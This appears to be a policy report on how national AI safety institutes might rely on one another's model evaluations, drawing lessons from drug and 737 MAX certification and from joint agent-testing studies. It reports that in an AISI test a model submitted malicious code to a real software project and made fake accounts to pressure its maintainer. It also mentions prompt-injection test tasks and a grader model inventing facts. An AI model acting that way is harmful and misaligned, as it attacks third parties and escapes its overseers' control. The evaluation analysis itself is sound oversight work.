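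The later evidence thus favoured the FDA's refusal. The EMA's original decision may still have been reasonable, because conditional approval lets regulators act under uncertainty when patients have few alternatives. But anyone who treated the 2014 approval as a plain "yes" would have missed how unsure the EMA was, which was the most important information.

### How the 737 MAX was certified

Aviation relies on a single authority more openly than medicine does. The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and other countries usually validate that certificate by examining selected points instead of repeating the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing aircraft, and it approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

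Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down in some conditions. A fault in a single sensor could set it off.

The authorities that relied on the FAA were in practice relying largely on Boeing. American law lets the FAA delegate compliance checks to a manufacturer's own engineers. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to a Department of Transportation OIG audit reported in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The auditors concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

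The most useful account for other regulators is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The panel criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, but did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. The responsible FAA office was short of experienced engineers, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

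The panel also found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete system and that Boeing did not update them consistently as it turned a relatively mild system into a much more aggressive one. Even with the entire file, a foreign authority would have struggled to see the danger, because nobody had written the analysis that would have revealed it. To rely safely on another regulator's assessment, an authority needs access to all of it, but must also find out who did the work and what they left out.

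The certificate also covered only compliance with the rules, and the aircraft could comply with them and still be unsafe. After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed MCAS and drafted a report in February 2019 that found no violation of the rules, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. A foreign authority that read "certified" as "safe" was mistaking compliance for safety.

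### The groundings of March 2019

China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and pointed out that two newly delivered aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. The same day, the FAA told other countries that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or act.

According to the House Committee, the authorities of Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had also grounded the aircraft by 12 March. Britain's regulator called its order a precaution and said it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. That evening the FAA replied that its own review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had given it data that would justify one.

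Canada acted on 13 March, after its experts compared satellite tracking data from the two flights. The United States followed a few hours later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that Boeing had called that morning and shown him the two flight paths overlaid. Investigators had also found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. The FAA cited this physical evidence and newly refined satellite data.

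Nothing in this record shows that the first authorities to ground the MAX had analysed the crash better than the FAA, and they probably knew less. But they may still have made the better decision, because the two crashes were by themselves strong evidence of a fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the worldwide average as one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If the MAX had made 500,000 flights at a rate of one crash per 2.5 million, the chance of exactly two crashes would be 1.6%. If a fault had made crashes ten times as frequent, the chance would be 27%, or about 17 times as high. Someone who had thought such a fault 10% likely before the crashes should therefore have raised that to about 65%.

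Anyone could have done this calculation from news reports. A government weighing some weeks of cancelled flights against another crash should ground the planes at a probability well below 65%. The FAA wanted a physical link between the accidents, which is sensible to require before naming a cause but is a very demanding test for a temporary grounding. So the regulators probably disagreed less about the facts than about how much evidence a precaution requires.

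The number of countries that grounded the aircraft added little evidence, either, because they all knew about the same two crashes and could watch one another's decisions. Countries could ground it early because each had kept the legal power to depart from the FAA's judgment. If they had been bound to recognise American decisions, the aircraft would have kept flying everywhere until 13 March.

### What changed after the crashes

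The FAA invited the foreign authorities onto the joint panel, which recommended that the FAA share safety information as widely as possible after an accident. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 in response to the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

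The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did its own review of the redesigned 737 MAX instead of accepting the FAA's. The FAA allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. They agreed on nearly everything, but EASA explicitly allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning and barred autopilot use on certain high-precision landings. Canada also did its own review and let pilots silence the warning.

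This is reliance as the WHO defines it. EASA used much of the work Boeing and the FAA had done, but it examined the parts it had reason to doubt and imposed its own conditions. The extra review took about ten weeks, which is short compared with a grounding of some twenty months.

### How AI differs

An AI institute that wanted to rely on a stronger one would have less time than aviation or drug regulators have. The joint panel gives five years as a typical length for a major aircraft certification, and even South Africa's shorter route for new drugs takes 446 days. AI developers often replace a model sooner than that. This favors reliance, because a small institute that repeats every test may finish after the model is obsolete. But it also leaves little time to read the stronger institute's assessment properly, and reading it properly is what makes reliance safer than recognition.

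Frequent updates also make it harder to know whether two institutes evaluated the same product. A drug regulator can compare ingredients and factories, but an AI developer can change a model's safeguards or settings without changing its name, so a verdict on one version may not apply to the version on sale in another country. Testing only what has changed is risky too. American rules let Boeing leave unaffected parts of an older design unassessed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this process did not adequately address how multiple changes add up and interact. The same problem could arise with a new AI model that is officially a small update.

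Drug regulators have a common format for applications and broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. AI institutes have no comparable standard for how many tokens to allow, how hard to try to draw out an ability or what result counts as dangerous. A small institute that adopts another's "no danger found" result also adopts these choices, and it can't correct for them unless it receives the test settings and the records of the runs. It will also have to answer some local questions itself, such as whether a model's safeguards work in the national language.

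Mistakes in AI testing may also stay hidden for longer. Within days of the second crash, authorities around the world knew that something might be wrong with the MAX, and ataluren's makers had to run further trials. The countries that grounded the MAX early could correct their reliance on the FAA because the failure was public. But an institute that relies on another's clean result may get no such warning if the result is wrong.

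## What the AI institutes' own tests and disputes show

A small institute could guard against a wrong result from a stronger one by repeating some of its tests. Singapore's and South Korea's institutes tried something close to this in a study they published in June 2026. Both ran the same tests on the same AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases), using testing systems they had built separately.

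### The same scenarios in two pipelines

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 scenarios, six from each institute. In each, an agent doing an ordinary office job came across sensitive information. In one, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. Each institute ran three agents, called Models A, B and C, ten times on every scenario. An AI grader checked each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about doing the job correctly and some about handling the data safely.

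Singapore used its own software, while South Korea built its pipeline on Inspect, which the British institute developed. The pipelines also differed in how the agent accessed its tools and talked to the simulated user.

| Scenarios | Model | Runs fully correct and safe, Singapore's pipeline | Same, Korea's pipeline | Correctness criteria met, Singapore's pipeline | Same, Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
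| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 89.7% | 74.2% |

In five of the six rows, the two pipelines' rates of fully correct and safe runs are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where Singapore's rate is at least 50% and South Korea's is below 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time in a single comparison, but this was the largest of six.

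The gap comes entirely from correctness. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's, so the two institutes' results on leaks were nearly the same. In the delayed laptop case, Model B met every safety criterion in both pipelines, while Models A and C met only between 43% and 58% of them. The pipelines used different software, tools and conversation methods, so a finding that appears in both deserves more trust than one that appears in only one.

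On Korea's scenarios, Singapore's pipeline ranked Model B first for correctness, C second and A third, while Korea's ranked A first, B second and C third. Part of the difference arises because Singapore left out 17 runs that did not finish within its limit, eight of which were Model C's. If we count those runs as complete failures, Singapore's scores become 81.3% for A, 86.5% for B and 79.0% for C. This puts A ahead of C, as in Korea's results, but B is still first.

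Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built pipelines, even after efforts to align them. Two institutes can get different results without either making a mistake. Model B may do better with Singapore's tools than with South Korea's, in which case both scores are correct answers to slightly different questions. A usable question therefore has to specify the tools and the simulated user as well as the token budget.

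The study also describes how a test can make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that never opens a confidential file cannot leak it, so Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent failed before it could have leaked anything. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, 2.5% of the safety criteria were marked this way in Singapore's pipeline and 19.1% in Korea's. An institute that counted these cases as safe would mistake incompetence for good behaviour, and its clean results would be weak evidence about the safety of a more capable model.

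### The grader that both institutes used

A fourth model, Model D, graded the runs in both pipelines, and the institutes shared the scenarios and criteria. Their agreement in five of the six rows is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

People checked about a tenth of the runs by hand. They agreed with Model D's grading on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's, so Model D was probably accurate on most factual points. But a run counts as fully correct and safe only if it meets every criterion, so one grading mistake can change a run's result. In Singapore's sample, three of the 408 criteria were disputed, which affected three of the 36 runs. Korea's sample had 18 disputed criteria, which could have affected up to half of its runs.

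Most disputes were about interpretation. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems and remove any sensitive data, but it read only the titles. Model D rated the run safe because the agent had never seen the sensitive data. The human reviewer said the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove sensitive data.

Model D also played the user in both pipelines and sometimes invented facts. In one flight-booking run, the agent reported it could not find the confirmed reservation. Model D replied with a made-up confirmation number and flight times, and the agent continued as if they were real.

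Another grader could regrade the existing records without repeating the runs. This would show how much the results depend on Model D, but it would not make the two institutes independent, because AI graders from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Where native speakers are the best judges

AI graders did much worse in a larger exercise by nine members of the international network. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two AI graders marked every result as a pass or a fail, as did people from the institutes with expertise in each language.

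The larger grader disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. All of these rates are well above the 8% of runs with a disputed criterion in Singapore's later sample. One likely reason is that the later study used narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password, while graders in the joint exercise had to decide whether an agent's behaviour as a whole was acceptable.

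Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, both graders disagreed with Kenya's annotators on roughly 45% of the tasks about sensitive information. The graders were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human annotators. An institute that relied on a lenient grader would have low sensitivity no matter how many tasks it ran.

Local annotators can also explain a result that outsiders might misread. In some tasks, an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent would read while working for an innocent user. The agents did better on these tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which handled Farsi, suspected that the agents were worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, since their tools also failed more often in Farsi. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

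A pass in English may not hold in another language, either. South Korea's institute compared the marks for 239 results in English and Korean. Of the 112 that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean. A country that adopted the English results would have missed all 50 failures.

The human marks are an imperfect answer key. Seah and colleagues write that one annotator sometimes saw harm where another did not, and each agent attempted each task only once. Still, a small institute with fluent annotators may well be the strongest body on questions about its own language, even if it is far behind on hacking. Suppose it has a competence of 0.85 on such questions and two larger institutes have 0.65 each. The larger two have combined odds of 3.4, which is lower than its 5.7, so its verdict should stand even if both disagree.

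### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

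On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says developers could again give Britain early access to their models without going against the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

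Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer for at least one model, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story. The timing was also bad, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before that story (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

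A country that had planned to adopt the British institute's verdicts before new models came out could no longer count on having them, even though the institute lost no staff, money or computing power in those weeks. A body's record of accuracy does not show whether it will be able to test the next model.

Having a backup helps a little. Suppose a country relies on a body that is right 90% of the time but loses access for 17 days a year, and that new models arrive evenly through the year. If the country can only guess during those days, its average accuracy is 88.1%. A backup that is right 70% of the time raises this to 89.1%. Adding three independent bodies, each right 70% of the time, to the strongest one gives about the same gain of one percentage point.

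A backup body has to keep its access to models when the first body loses access. A second institute outside the United States might lose access too, because it would depend on the same American companies. Stan notes that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The American centre would have kept its access, but other countries would have needed the centre to share its findings.

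### An incident at the British institute

The strongest body can also cause problems through its own tests. In July 2026, during a test by the British institute, AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI calls this an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other programs depend on. On 1 October, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its tests and the work that remained. Later that month, it published an investigation of the model's behaviour.

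An institute that must suspend its most dangerous tests while it makes such changes cannot assess the abilities that most worry other countries. The tests most likely to cause an accident are also the ones small institutes are least able to run themselves. If several institutes use the same software to contain models during tests, a flaw in it could force them all to stop testing at the same time.

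Other institutes can at least learn from a published investigation. An institute that had only ever copied British verdicts would find this harder, because it would have no test environment of its own to compare.

### Four options for a small institute

Suppose a stronger body has just reported whether a new model has a dangerous ability. A small institute with limited staff could:

- adopt the verdict;
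- audit the method, by reading the test settings and the records of the runs;
- repeat the test independently;
- adopt the verdict and spend its time testing something else.

The following example compares these options using only assumed numbers. The small institute from the earlier example detects 40% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. Before testing, the chance of danger is 50%, and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. An audit wrongly overturns 1% of the stronger body's correct verdicts. Costs and harms are expressed as multiples of the cost of one full test by the small institute.

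| Input | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the stronger body | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Correlation between the two bodies' misses | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Share of the stronger body's errors that an audit finds | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Cost of an audit | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Harm from a wrong decision | 200 | 5 to 200 |
| Harm from an error on the other question, relative to the first | 50% | 10% to 100% |

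An audit corrects 30% of the stronger body's errors, which are 10% of its verdicts, and spoils 1% of the other 90%. The gain in accuracy is

0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.021

Multiplying by the harm of 200 and subtracting the cost of 0.2 gives a net benefit of 4.0.

A repeated test helps when the stronger body misses a danger and the small institute catches it. If their misses were independent, the small institute would catch 40% of the dangers that the stronger body missed. With a correlation of 0.1, it catches only about 25%. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe cases that the stronger body judged correctly. Since half of all cases are dangerous, the gain is

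0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.008

The net benefit is 0.6, because a full test costs 1.

Testing a different question, one that nobody has examined, raises accuracy on it from 50% to 69.5%. An error on that question does half as much harm, so the net benefit is 0.195 × 100 − 1 = 18.5. Adopting the verdict and doing nothing more is the baseline, so its net benefit is zero.

### Which inputs change the choice

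In the next table, each row changes the middle case as described and leaves everything else alone.

| Change | Audit | Repeat | Test something else | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.6 | 18.5 | Test something else |
| Stronger body is right 80% of the time | 10.2 | 4.2 | 18.5 | Test something else |
| Stronger body is right 95% of the time | 0.9 | −1.0 | 18.5 | Test something else |
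| Other question matters only 10% as much | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 | Audit |
| Danger on the other question is only 10% likely | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | Audit |
| A wrong decision does a harm of 5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Adopt |
| A miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm | 8.2 | 5.7 | −1.0 | Audit |
| Same, and the two bodies' misses are independent | 8.2 | 10.1 | −1.0 | Repeat |

The stronger body's accuracy affects how much an audit or a repeated test is worth, but not which option is best. The harm an error on the other question would do matters much more. Testing that question is better than an audit if an error on it would do at least about 13% as much harm as an error on the first.

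The result changes when misses are more harmful than false alarms. A government would then restrict an unexamined model by default, since the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A clean result from the small institute still leaves a 38% chance of danger, which is too high to lift the restriction if a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm. The test therefore costs money without changing the decision. The same institute can be useful as a second check on a stronger body, because its rare reports of danger are reliable.

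Whether that second check should be a new test or an audit depends on how correlated the two bodies' misses are. If the misses are independent, the small institute's test catches 40% of the dangers that the stronger body missed, while an audit catches 30%. At a correlation of 0.1, the test catches only 25%, so the audit is the better choice, and it is also cheaper. At about 0.2, repeating the test barely improves accuracy even in the middle case. A repeated test that borrows the stronger body's tasks and grader is therefore probably poor value.

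The value of an audit depends on how much the stronger body shares. If the small institute can read only a summary and finds 10% of the errors, the audit's net benefit falls to zero. If it has full records and finds 50%, the net benefit doubles to 8.0. The audit's cost matters less, because an audit that cost as much as a full test would still have a net benefit of 3.2.

In the middle case, a small institute that was right about 70% of the time on both dangerous and safe models would gain nothing by repeating the test, because the stronger body's result would always outweigh its own.

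### The case for specialising

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that even the British institute should focus on work where it can contribute something others can't. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and warn against overstretching them. They suggest subjects such as AI verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They also think the institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower.

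Their argument applies even more strongly to a small institute, which has fewer people to spread across subjects. The worked example also supports it, provided that the institute can find an important question nobody else has answered and is accurate enough for its answer to matter. Language is an obvious place to look for such a question. Kenya's institute recommends investing in annotators fluent in Kiswahili, whom institutes in London or Washington could not replace with more computing power.

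In the joint exercise, Singapore ran the main tests, and other institutes contributed translations and judged the results in their own languages. This specialisation saved the other institutes from each building a full pipeline, but a fault in Singapore's pipeline could have affected the results in every language.

### The case for keeping some duplication

In the study by Baek and colleagues, the two institutes built separate environments to find out whether this affected the results. They treated the differences as part of the design instead of trying to remove them all. They also wanted to share expertise and strengthen their ability to test agents. Without the second pipeline, nobody would have known how much Model B's score of 58.3% depended on the setup.

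The worked example values a repeated test only for its effect on one decision, so it leaves out other benefits. Repeated tests build a record that governments could use to estimate each body's accuracy and find out which errors the bodies share. They also keep staff in practice, and people who never run a full test will probably become worse at auditing other people's tests.

An institute can check a stronger body's results by repeating only some of its tests. If a fault in the stronger body's pipeline spoils one test in five, an institute that accurately repeats five tests chosen at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one spoiled result. With ten tests, the chance is 89%. The check works only if the institute doesn't share the fault, so it should use different software and a different grader where it can.

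That conflicts with another of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals, to make Inspect the standard tool for public bodies and private testing firms. They expect this to lower costs for newcomers considerably. But fewer institutes would then have a separate tool for finding faults in Inspect. Singapore and South Korea learned more by comparing Inspect with in-house software than they would have by running Inspect twice.

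Specialists' marks also need checking. In the joint exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's marks for the English tasks. A second group of Kiswahili speakers could review a sample of Kenya's marks, which would take little extra work because the runs already exist.
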